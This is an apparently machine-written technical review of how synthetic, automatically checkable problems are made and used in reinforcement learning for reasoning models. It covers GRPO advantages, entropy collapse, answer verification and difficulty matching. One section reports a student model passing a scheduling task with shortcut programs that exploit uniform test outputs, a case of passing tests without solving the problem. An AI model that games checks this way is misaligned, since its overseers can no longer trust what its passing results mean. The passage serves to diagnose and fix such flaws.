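# Synthetic problems in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, and whether the gains carry over to mathematics

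## Background: training on checkable problems, and why more real problems stop helping

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model practises on problems for which a computer program can verify the answer. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a program can compare a final number with the known answer or run code against tests. The gains can be large. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), reports that DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2% on the mathematics contest AIME 2024, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning, scored 71.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, they scored 36.2%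 and 50.0%.

Good problems are scarce, though, and adding more of the same kind soon brings little improvement. One remedy is to have a language model write new ones. It is an open question whether the new problems help more than extra real ones would, and whether training on machine-written code tasks or puzzles also makes a model better at mathematics, which it did not practise. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both questions together in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, work done largely at Meta's research laboratory FAIR.

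### One training step

The model that reinforcement learning is meant to improve is called the target model. For each problem, it writes a group of complete attempts, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. A response limit caps the number of tokens in each rollout. The checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The share of correct rollouts is the problem's pass rate for that model.

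The algorithm next works out how much better each rollout did than its group. This quantity is the advantage. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, its simplest form is the reward minus the group mean:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose the model makes 8 rollouts, of which 2 are correct and get a reward of 1, and 6 are wrong and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, with each wrong rollout weighted a third as much as each correct one. If all 8 rollouts were correct or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the problem would contribute nothing to the update.

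Subtracting an average in this way makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction, as Liu and colleagues explain. The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses that prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dropped the second network and took the baseline from the group of answers, which gave the method its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO needs more rollouts per problem because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, an answer's value now depends entirely on the other answers in its group.

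The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the worked case that deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. If only one rollout in eight were correct, that rollout would get +2.65, compared with +0.875 without the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias because the division gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard. The remedy is to leave out the division, which gives the formula above. That formula appears in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, and Sancaktar and colleagues also use it.

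### Kinds of problem and kinds of test

A real problem is one that people wrote, for instance for a programming or mathematics contest. A synthetic problem comes from a language model or a program. A language model that writes problems is called the teacher, and it usually starts from a seed, such as a solved contest question or a few dozen lines of code. A second model, the student, tries the new problem so that developers can estimate its difficulty from the student's pass rate. The student need not be the target model, and a problem that is easy for one may be too hard for the other.

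A task type, which papers often call an environment, is a set of problems that share a format and a checking rule. One task type is writing a program that reproduces given outputs, and another is predicting what a given program will print. Developers can train on synthetic problems alone or add them to a set of real ones. Only the second approach is called augmentation. Developers can also use a curriculum, which is a schedule for varying the difficulty of the problems during training.

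A test is in-domain if its problems are of the same kind as the training problems, and out-of-domain otherwise. If a model trained on synthetic algebra does better on a mathematics test, the gain is in-domain, even if the test questions are new. If a model trained only on code makes the same gain, it is out-of-domain, and only this kind of gain is evidence that a skill has carried over. Many studies of synthetic problems both train and test on mathematics, so the gains they report are not evidence of carry-over.

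Gains from training on one subject do not automatically carry over to another. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested carry-over in the opposite direction, from mathematics to other subjects. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Scores rose steadily on both easy and hard mathematics tests but only marginally on code and science, and the larger models got worse at logic-grid puzzles.

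Three tests come up repeatedly below. LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so evaluators can choose problems newer than a model's training data. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and related fields, taken from the larger MATH collection. The AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, has two papers a year, each with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The median entrant has historically solved four to six questions.

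The best models now score close to 100% on both mathematics tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the top systems' scores are so close that it no longer separates them. On Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which covers the 2024 and 2025 papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 98.1% in April 2026. Vals AI has stopped running new models on that test and has also retired its *MATH 500* leaderboard, where the top score was 96.4%. On Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, GPT-5 scored 99.4%. Small models score much lower. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the experiments below, got 44.4% on MATH-500 in the Vals AI runs. The two tests can therefore still be used to rank training methods for small and mid-sized models, which is their only use here. *MathArena* (2025) also reports strong signs that some models' training data included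 questions from AIME 2024.

Scores come in two main forms. Pass@1 is the average pass rate over the test, and pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Evaluators usually draw more than k samples and compute the chance that a random k of them include a success. If c of n samples are correct, that chance is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A problem with 2 correct answers in 20 samples contributes 0.10 to pass@1 and about 0.76 to pass@10. A method can raise one without changing the other. If only pass@1 rises, this often means the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, while a rise in pass@k suggests that it can solve a wider range of problems.

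### Why checkable problems are scarce

Language models were initially trained on text that people had put online for other reasons, but no comparable store of exercises existed for reinforcement learning. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) distinguishes the documents used in the first phase of training from the tasks used in reinforcement learning. A task needs a starting situation that can be restored exactly, a clear statement of what is wanted, tools and a grader.

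Software comes closest to supplying all of these ready-made, but even there few candidate problems are usable. Hall describes how SWE-bench, a test built from real repairs to open-source programs, was made. Its makers collected a little over 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. About one in eight, or 11,407, had been accepted, were linked to a described problem and came with a changed test. Around 80% of those would not run properly once rebuilt, leaving 2,294 tasks. OpenAI later paid 93 experienced programmers to review 1,699 of them. The reviewers flagged more than two thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious faults, and OpenAI kept 500. A later audit found that about a sixth of those 500 were also broken.

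Contest problems are cleaner, since the organisers supply answers or tests, but new ones appear slowly. The AIME, for example, has thirty questions a year. Developers have been willing to spend heavily on more material. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year.

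### Why volume alone disappoints

Training on more real problems does not guarantee a better model. Sancaktar and colleagues saw scores level off early whether they trained on 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems. They link the plateau to the falling randomness of the model's output and the mix of difficulties in the problem set.

The usual measure of that randomness is entropy, defined as −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. A model that gives two tokens a 50% chance each has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), while one that gives 99% to the first and 1% to the second has an entropy of 0.06. When entropy is low, repeated attempts look alike, and if they all fail in the same way, the algorithm has no success to reinforce.

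Training lowers entropy because each time the model produces a correct rollout, training makes that rollout more likely, so the model produces it more often and it is reinforced again. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a run with a model trained to search for information, in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps and the model stopped exploring.

Entropy falls even though the advantages in each group sum to zero, as in the worked case above, where the two correct rollouts carry +1.5 in total and the six wrong ones −1.5. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, prove that a rollout with a positive advantage lowers entropy and one with a negative advantage raises it, provided the model already gave that rollout a high enough probability. The effect grows with that probability. In their measurements on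 Qwen3-4B-Base, the model was consistently more confident in its correct rollouts than in its wrong ones, so the correct rollouts lowered entropy more than the wrong ones raised it.

Researchers disagree about how closely the final score depends on entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted the relation R = −a·e^H + b between score R and entropy H, with a and b as constants. Under this formula, the score rises as entropy falls, up to a maximum of b − a when entropy reaches zero. But the relation describes runs with no intervention to keep entropy up. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added a term that held entropy near its starting level, and accuracy on AIME 2024 kept climbing and ended above that of the ordinary run. They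 also found that entropy predicts scores poorly on most tests. Li and colleagues used a different method to control entropy and kept a model improving for up to four times as long. A plateau therefore depends partly on the training recipe, and an early one is weak evidence that the problems can no longer improve the model.

Difficulty is the other reason that more real problems stop helping. Sancaktar and colleagues argue that in a typical collection of real problems, the hardest ones waste computation early in training because the model never solves them, while the easy ones supply most of the updates during the period when entropy is falling. Hard real problems also seldom build on the easy ones in the same set. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes how, as training proceeds, the model comes to solve a growing share of problems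 nearly every time. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) traces most plateaus in the training of one small model to problems that were too easy or effectively impossible, or to faulty checks that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning.

Experiments on the number of distinct problems are consistent with this. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 600 mathematics problems and got results comparable to those from about 17,000. Tan and colleagues held the total amount of training fixed and repeated smaller sets more often. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but at 100 the model clearly overfitted. Both findings come from training on a single subject, and the first from a model already specialised in it, which limits how far they count against the complaint that problems are scarce. The scarce problems are probably those of new kinds and suitable difficulty. In most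 of Jin and colleagues' comparisons between problem sets of equal size, the less varied set led to lower entropy.

The plateau is not universal. *CUA-Gym* (2026) compares training on sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 synthesized tasks in which a model operates a computer. The larger sets gave better results throughout training, and performance with the largest showed no sign of levelling off. In *Golden Goose* (2026), small models that had stopped improving under standard training began to improve again when trained on multiple-choice tasks made from internet text. More data can evidently still help when it contains something the model has not yet mastered.

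### The experiments of Sancaktar and colleagues

Sancaktar and colleagues trained three models: Llama3.1-8B Instruct from Meta, and Qwen3-8B Base and Qwen2.5-32B Base from Alibaba. "Instruct" means that the model had already been tuned to follow instructions, and "Base" that it had not. The numbers before "B" give the size in billions of parameters. Most of the detailed comparisons use Qwen3-8B alone. The training problems are all code, so the mathematics tests are strictly out-of-domain. The models were trained without explicit reasoning traces, and it is uncertain how far the findings extend to models that reason at length before answering.

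For each problem, the target model makes 8 rollouts. The algorithm is a version of GRPO with the simple advantage and without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. GRPO normally limits how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability to about 20% either way. To counter falling entropy, this version loosens the upper limit to 25%, but entropy still fell. Jin and colleagues prevented entropy collapse in a different model with an upper limit of 28%, so a somewhat different setting might have delayed the plateau.

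| Test | Role | Problems | Samples per problem | Weight of one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to May 2025 | in-domain | 454 | 20 | 0.2 points |
| MATH-500 | out-of-domain | 500 | 10 | 0.2 points |
| AIME 2024 | out-of-domain | 30 | 64 | 3.3 points |

The paper also reports scores on easy, medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to January 2025. This period overlaps with the main one, so the two sets of code results are not independent. The models sample at a temperature of 0.2 at test time, compared with 1.0 in training. The lower temperature makes sampling much less random, which tends to make repeated answers similar and narrow the gap between pass@1 and pass@k.

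Most comparisons average three training seeds, meaning three runs that differ only in their random choices. These are unrelated to the seeds from which a teacher writes problems. The main comparison on the 32-billion-parameter model uses two training seeds. The main results appear as curves of score against training steps, without tables of final values. The plots and accompanying text usually make the direction of an effect clear, but its size has to be estimated by eye, so small differences between curves deserve little weight.

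## From seed material to a problem with a checkable answer

Once the teacher has turned a seed into a new problem, a program or a model has to supply the correct answer. This step matters more in reinforcement learning than in most other kinds of training, because the stored answer determines which rollouts earn a reward. Suppose the stored answer to a mathematics problem is wrong and the target model makes 8 rollouts. Five reach the true answer, one reaches the stored answer, and two go wrong in other ways. Only the rollout that matches the stored answer gets a reward of 1. Its advantage is +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each, so the update makes the mistake more likely.

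### Choosing the seed

Seeding with code goes back to OSS-Instruct, which Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Magicoder* (2023). Earlier methods had a teacher model write thousands of tasks from very little material. Code Alpaca, for example, produced 20,000 tasks from 21 examples. Such a set may mostly reflect the teacher's biases, which Wei and colleagues wanted to counter with code from outside the model.

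Magicoder started with 80,000 files from starcoderdata, a large filtered collection of openly licensed code. Half were in Python and the rest in eight other languages. The method took 1 to 15 consecutive lines at random from each file and asked a teacher model to write a problem and a solution inspired by them. One line of shell script led to a task about generating an error file from a dataset, and a few import statements led to one about training an agent to control an electric motor. About 75,000 problems remained after cleaning.

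Wei and colleagues used them for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, the score of CodeLlama-Python-7B rose from 37.8% to 60.4%. When they fine-tuned on functions and comments taken directly from open-source projects, the model got worse, so the benefit came from what the teacher wrote from the fragments. They also kept some faulty items, such as incomplete solutions, because they believed a model could still learn from them. That is reasonable when the model imitates a text and can pick up useful steps from it, but not when its only feedback on a problem is whether its answer was right or wrong.

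Sancaktar and colleagues use the same code collection for reinforcement learning. Their fragments are longer, at 25 to 50 consecutive lines, and they instruct the teacher to work the fragment's core logic into the new problem. Their other seeds come from real programming questions that a model solved during an earlier training run, and for these they give the teacher the successful program.

Solved contest questions resemble the problems in programming tests and are known to be solvable. But their supply is limited, the hardest are excluded because the model has not solved them, and the new problems may be close variations on ones already in the training set. Random code is practically unlimited and covers subjects that contests rarely touch, but much of it is routine, so the teacher has to invent more of the puzzle. The training results discussed later bear on which source trains a better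 model.

Another approach is to start from problems that the target model fails. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, first trained a model on real mathematics problems for 200 steps and recorded its accuracy a on each problem x in every pass t through the data. A problem counted as a weakness if accuracy never reached 50% and was falling over time:

$$F(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \max_t a_t(x) < 0.5 \ \text{ and the slope of } a_t(x) \text{ is negative, otherwise } 0$$

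Read literally, the formula excludes problems the model never solves, since a success rate that stays at zero has no downward slope, but Liang and colleagues describe the rule as covering them.

For the 32-billion-parameter model, 1,905 of 17,545 problems qualified. A language model listed the concepts behind each one, and the procedure recombined concepts from the same branch of mathematics, favouring those that often occur together. One problem the model had failed was about two points on opposite sides of a triangle's plane, and its concepts included distances in three dimensions and the properties of equilateral triangles. A new problem linked to it describes a circle of radius r and a point from which the two tangents meet at 60° and have length r√3. The task is to find the distance from the point to the centre, which is 2r.

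Each subject gets new problems in proportion to the model's failure rate in it, so a subject where the model fails 20% of the problems gets four times as many new ones as a subject where it fails 5%.

There is some direct evidence that failures are a good guide to choosing training problems. In a side experiment, Liang and colleagues trained one model on 40,000 existing problems that resembled the failed ones and another on 40,000 picked at random. The first model did better. The second soon mastered its problems, which then stopped producing updates.

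The main results are also positive, though smaller than the headline figures suggest. Compared with training for the same number of steps on the original problems alone, the method raised the average over eight mathematics tests from 46.7% to 56.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.7% to 68.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one. These averages count a single attempt at each AIME question. Using the paper's own averages over 32 attempts instead reduces the gain from 10.0 points to 8.3 for the smaller model and from 7.7 to 4.3 for the larger. All eight tests are in mathematics, so the gains are in-domain.

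The seed that takes the least work to prepare is a description of the task. *Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with only a user's description of the task and its input and output formats. A teacher model, GPT-4o, turns this into keywords, and a search tool uses them to find matching passages in a library such as Wikipedia. The teacher then writes problems from the passages and the description. Training on 500 such problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 62.5% to 91.7%. That nearly matched the result of reinforcement learning on the full set of human-written problems.

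Variety is harder to get this way. If the user adds an example, the teacher tends to copy it. Given a question about the degree of a polynomial, it wrote three more on the same topic. Guo and colleagues therefore have the teacher first describe such problems in general terms, then write new ones from both the description and the example. The next batch ranged from a linear equation to topology and number theory.

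The wider range also let in a problem about an elliptic curve that does not exist, one whose coefficient a_p equals 1 for every prime p. The problem asks for a₂₅, and the stored answer is the one the usual rule gives, 1² − 5 = −4.

### Turning a program into a problem

Sancaktar and colleagues avoid much of this trouble by having their teacher, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, write a function f and one or more inputs for it. A computer runs f on each input i and records the output o = f(i), so no model has to work out the answer. They build four task types this way. Induction, abduction and deduction follow *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a model sets itself such tasks. The fourth is fuzzing, a search for inputs that expose a fault.

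| Task type | What the solver sees | What the solver must give | When the reward is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | a description in words and some input–output pairs | a program | the program gives the right output for every input, including hidden ones |
| Abduction | a program and an output | an input | the program turns that input into the given output |
| Deduction | a program and an input | the output | the answer equals the output from running the program |
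| Fuzzing | a program, a test of it and a pre-test | an input | the input passes the pre-test and makes the test fail |

The reward is 0 in all other cases. For an induction problem with k inputs and a proposed program f̂, the rule is

$$r = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \hat f(i_1) = o_1,\ \ldots,\ \hat f(i_k) = o_k, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A program that gets four outputs out of five right gets no reward. The solver sees only some of the input-output pairs, and the rest are hidden tests, so memorising the visible pairs is not enough.

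One of the paper's examples starts from a short program that solved a contest puzzle about dice. The lowest face is 2, and the program has to print a number of rolls that could produce a given total x. It prints x // 2, which is half of x rounded down. The teacher kept the dice but wrote a function for a different question. The new function takes a total and returns the number of combinations of rolls that add up to it, where each die shows 2 to 6 and order does not matter.

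The function builds its count one face at a time. It keeps a list dp, where dp[s] is the number of ways to reach the sum s with the faces used so far, and starts with dp[0] = 1. For each face, it goes through the sums in increasing order and adds dp[s − face] to dp[s]. For a total of 6, twos alone give one way (2+2+2). Threes add a second (3+3), fours add a third (2+4), fives add none, and sixes add a fourth (6).

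Running the function also gives 3 combinations for a total of 7 and 6 for a total of 8. For the induction task, the student gets input-output pairs like these and has to write a program that reproduces them. The student succeeded in 7 of 8 attempts.

The inputs determine how much such a problem tests. The old contest answer, x // 2, matches the new function for every total from 0 to 5 and for 7. If the teacher had chosen only from these totals, the student could have earned full marks with the seed's program. Including a total of 6 rules that out, since 6 // 2 is 3 and the right answer is 4.

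The dice function can also illustrate the other task types, although the paper uses it only for induction. An abduction problem would show the code and the output 2 and ask for an input. The checker would accept either 4 or 5, because it runs the function on the solver's answer. A deduction problem would give the total 8 and ask for the output. A fuzzing problem might include a test that raising the total by one never lowers the number of combinations. The input 6 would make this test fail, because 6 has 4 combinations and 7 has only 3. The pre-test would require a whole number, so that the solver could not get credit for entering a word.

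Executing f guarantees that the stored output is what f returns, as long as f involves no randomness. This is enough for abduction and deduction. Induction also depends on the teacher's description, which execution does not check. If the description is misleading, a student may write a program that matches it and still fail.

### Answers when the question comes first

Many other methods have the teacher write the question first and find the answer afterwards, so the two may not match, even in programming. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a set of synthetic coding tasks with solutions and tests, in which the expected outputs were chosen by vote. A manual check of 150 tasks found that 90.0% were well defined, 87.3% had a correct solution and 87.3% had correct expected outputs. Almost all the wrong outputs (94%) were empty and came from tasks that asked for a function without specifying how the program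 should read its input. A simple filter removes these cases, which should bring the error rate of the expected outputs below 1%, but there is no similarly easy fix for the faulty solutions.

In subjects such as physics and logic, a program can still compute the answer to a question posed in words. *Loong* (Huang, Rishabh and colleagues, 2025) started from 8,729 human-vetted examples. One model call wrote a new question and another wrote code to answer it. The design also calls for a separate solution in ordinary prose, because two methods this different should rarely produce the same wrong answer.

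Whether the code ran and passed a judge model's check depended on the teacher's instructions. When the teacher imitated a few examples, 92.6% of the logic questions and 93.9% of the physics questions came with code that did both. When it was told to make the seeds more complex, 55.0% of the logic programs failed to run. In physics, 14.0% failed to run and the judge rejected another 29.8%.

GPT-4.1-mini scored 92% on the imitated physics questions and 62% on the more complex ones. Huang and colleagues infer that the complex ones are harder. That is probably partly true, but wrong stored answers would also lower the score.

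In mathematics there is often no program to run, so the usual substitute is agreement between several solutions. Liang and colleagues have a strong reasoning model solve each new problem repeatedly and keep the problem only if at least half of the answers agree. They tested the idea on MATH-500, where the true answers are known, using answers from a fairly weak teacher (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct).

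| Rule for accepting the teacher's answer | Problems kept | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 500 | 80.6% |
| The most common answer | 500 | 85.4% |
| The most common answer, if more than half of the attempts agree | 444 | 94.4% |
| The same, if the student also reaches it in at least a quarter of its attempts | 407 | 97.5% |

The last rule helps because the student seldom makes the same mistake as the teacher. But people wrote the problems in MATH-500, and those problems are sound, whereas synthetic problems may contradict themselves. One in the paper says that D is the midpoint of side BC of a triangle, then that BD is 3 longer than DC. The student never reproduced the stored answer, 15/2, so the last rule would have removed the problem. An impossible problem with a more tempting wrong answer could still get through.

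Before this stage, Liang and colleagues also have models rate each problem for accuracy and solvability, which removes 78% of the candidates. One rejected problem involves a triangle with angles of 60° at A and 90° at B, where AB is 4 and BC is 7. No such triangle exists, because the angles and AB fix BC at about 6.93.

Strict filters discard many problems, probably including some that are hard but valid. In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) generated 150,000 mathematics problems with three solutions each. All three solutions agreed on 30% of the problems, and at least two agreed on 60%. The team fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on each of these selections and on the unfiltered set. The model's average on two mathematics tests was 69.7% when all three solutions had to agree, 72.0% when at least two had to agree, and 73.0% with no filter. When the team cut the sets to equal size,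 all the methods they tried scored between 69.1% and 69.8%.

The number of problems therefore mattered more than the accuracy of the solutions. This probably does not hold for reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, a solution with a wrong last line still contains many sound steps for the model to imitate, but in reinforcement learning the reward depends only on the last line.

### How many wrong answers remain

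*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses hard mathematics problems as seeds and has a pool of strong models, the teachers, solve them. It accepts a solution to a seed only if the final answer matches the known one. Having several teachers helps because the best single teacher solved only 59 of 98 hard seeds in one attempt. The teachers also build new problems from these seeds. These problems have no human answer, so a teacher has to supply the reference answer.

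Three frontier models (GPT-5.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then judged the answers to a random sample of 150 of the new mathematics problems. All three rejected 12 of the answers (8.0%). A majority confirmed 80.0%, and at least one judge confirmed 89.3%.

Lu and colleagues reasonably emphasise the 8% rate of unanimous rejection, since a judge may fail to confirm a right answer because the problem is hard. But a fifth of the answers lacked majority support, so the true error rate could be well above 8%. The sample is also small, and chance alone would allow a unanimous rejection rate anywhere from about 5% to 13%.

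Unanimous rejection is also weaker evidence than it seems, because judges tend to share their errors. If each judge wrongly rejected a fifth of all right answers, independently of the others, all three would reject the same right answer only 0.8% of the time. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines four judge models that graded answers without a reference. Most of the other judges rejected 61% to 88% of the right answers that one judge had rejected, compared with 16% to 36% of those it had accepted. Some of the 12 rejected answers may be correct. Judges may also jointly accept a wrong answer, and counting their votes would not reveal it.

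A more direct way to test a judge is to show it altered answers. *VeRA* (2026) shows a judge five answers in random order. Two are the answer a program computed, and three are altered versions. The problem is kept if the judge classifies at least four correctly, which a judge guessing at random would do 19% of the time. On 50 AIME items with human judgments for comparison, this rule let through one bad item and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five to be classified correctly let through no bad items but rejected fourteen good ones.

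Even when the stored answer is correct, the reward can be wrong if the checker misjudges whether the model's answer matches it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, reports that rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of right ones on average. Differences in formatting and notation are common causes. The review also describes a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

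The damage from wrong stored answers is hard to measure, because sets of "wrong" answers often contain right ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rechecked a set of answers that an earlier study had labelled incorrect and excluded 16.4% of them, for example because a problem had several valid answers and the reference listed only one. Experiments on such a set could make training on wrong answers look less harmful than it is.

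### A problem that every attempt passed

Execution makes the stored outputs correct, but it does not ensure that they test much. Sancaktar and colleagues print one failure in full. The teacher had written a function that decides whether a set of tasks can all be done within a time limit. Each task has a duration, a deadline and a list of tasks that must come before it, and it may also have optional predecessors, which shorten it if they are already finished. The function goes through every possible set of finished tasks to find out whether any order works. This is demanding to program, but the student passed in all 8 attempts.

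The paper shows two of the passing programs. One adds up the durations and checks that the sum is within the time limit. The other also checks that the limit is no greater than the sum of the deadlines. Neither looks at the dependencies. The five inputs show why that was enough:

| Input | Sum of durations | Time limit | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 15 | True |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | True |
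| 3 | 7 | 9 | True |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | True |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | True |

The correct output is always True, so a program that ignored its input and returned True would have passed. Hidden tests do not help if their outputs are also all the same. The written description was also missing because of a formatting error, so the student had to guess the rule from the pairs alone, and adding up the durations was a sensible guess.

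Changing one deadline in the second input would have exposed the shortcut. That input has task X, with a duration of 7 and a deadline of 8, and task Y, with a duration of 6 and a deadline of 12. Y takes only 3 if X is already finished, so doing X first completes both by time 10. If Y's deadline were 9, no order would work, because Y would finish at 10 if X went first and X would finish at 13 if Y went first. The correct output would be False, but the durations would still add up to 13 and both student programs would still return True.

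The outputs do not vary, and the pass rate is 100% even though the problem's reference solution is long and intricate. Both suggest this kind of fault before anyone reads the student's code. A simple filter could catch the uniform outputs.

In this case the repair came from the revision loop, in which the teacher gets its problem back with the pass rate and sample solutions. The teacher was told that the examples might be too uniform or the function too easy, and was asked for a version that the student would solve 35% to 65% of the time. In its reasoning, the teacher noted that the student programs ignored the dependencies. Its new version gives each task a cost and adds a total budget. Optional predecessors now reduce a task's cost and leave its duration unchanged.

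The new problem has a proper description, and the correct outputs for its five inputs are True, True, False, False and False. The three False outputs are correct because, in order, a task depends on another that does not exist, a task takes longer than its deadline allows, and the costs exceed the budget. Adding up the durations now gives the right output for only two of the five inputs. The student's pass rate fell to 62.5%.

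The repair is only partial, because a program that checks the conditions but runs the tasks in the order listed would still get all five outputs right. The listed order works in both True cases, and no order works in the other three. The tests therefore don't check the search over possible orders, which is the hard part of the teacher's solution. A pass rate measures how hard it is to pass the tests, and passing them can be much easier than solving the problem in the description.

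## Matching the difficulty to the model being trained

A problem is useful for training only if the target model solves it in some rollouts and fails in others. Otherwise all the advantages are zero, even if the problem has a correct answer and demanding tests.

### How often a problem produces an update

Suppose the target model has a pass rate of p on a problem and makes 8 independent rollouts. All of them are correct with probability p⁸, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸. The chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is therefore

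$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) and *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) both give versions of this formula for groups of any size.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | Average total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 3.50 |
| 0.90 | 57% | 1.26 |
| 0.97 | 22% | 0.41 |

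The last column roughly measures the size of the update. It is the sum of the absolute values of a group's eight advantages, averaged over all groups, mixed or not. With the simple advantage, a group with k correct rollouts has a sum of k(8 − k)/4, which is 4 when half the rollouts are correct and 1.75 when only one is. The average is 14p(1 − p), so a problem with a 50% pass rate has about five times the effect of one with a 5% pass rate, although it produces mixed groups only three times as often.

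The original GRPO narrows this gap by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Koyluoglu proves that the total is then proportional to that standard deviation. A group with four successes counts 1.5 times as much as a group with one, compared with 2.3 times under the simple advantage.

Larger groups help with hard problems. Going from 8 rollouts to 16 doubles the computation and raises the chance that a problem with a 5% pass rate gets both correct and incorrect answers from 34% to 56%. No group size helps if the pass rate is exactly 0 or 1.

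*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a direct test of such problems. The experimenters collected 190 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts, and trained the model only on those. The advantages vanished, leaving the penalty for drifting from the starting model as the main influence on the update. Sancaktar and colleagues do not use that penalty, so their set-up would lack that influence too.

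All this assumes that the baseline is the group mean. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a variant that uses a baseline of 0.1 for groups without a correct answer. Each wrong answer then has an advantage of −0.1, so the update makes it less likely. This gives the model some information about what to avoid, but it still has no correct answer to learn from.

### How little of a large collection is usable

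Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 openly available mathematics problems and had GPT-OSS 120B attempt each one 8 times, with a response limit of 32,000 tokens. Only 12.2% of the problems, roughly 9,500, produced a mix of correct and incorrect answers. The model never solved 6.3% and always solved the rest, so about 88% of the collection gave no signal, mainly because the problems were too easy for a model this strong.

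The share of problems that give no signal depends heavily on the model and the collection. Koyluoglu ran the same kind of check with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B on 37,970 mathematics problems, and 51.4% gave no signal.

In a small test, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 120B for about one pass on 6,922 problems with the same mix of difficulties as the full collection. Training on only the 862 problems with mixed results, about an eighth of the data, gave a higher average score.

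To find out how much the choice of model matters, they gave GPT-OSS 120B the 15,470 problems that another model, GPT-5-nano, did not solve every time. Of these, 32.3% moved between the categories "never solved", "sometimes solved" and "always solved". Some of that movement is chance, since GPT-OSS 120B made eight fresh attempts at about 1,250 problems it had previously failed all eight times, and solved 9.5% of them at least once. The 32.3% figure also may not hold for the whole collection, because the selection left out every problem that GPT-5-nano always solved. Even so, a set of problems that suits one model is likely to contain many that do not suit another.

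Raising the response limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens also cut the share of the same 15,470 problems that GPT-OSS 120B never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%. About two thirds of the problems that had seemed unsolvable just needed longer answers. Lu and colleagues therefore count a problem as usable only if some rollouts are correct and others are not, and at least one correct rollout ends by itself within the limit.

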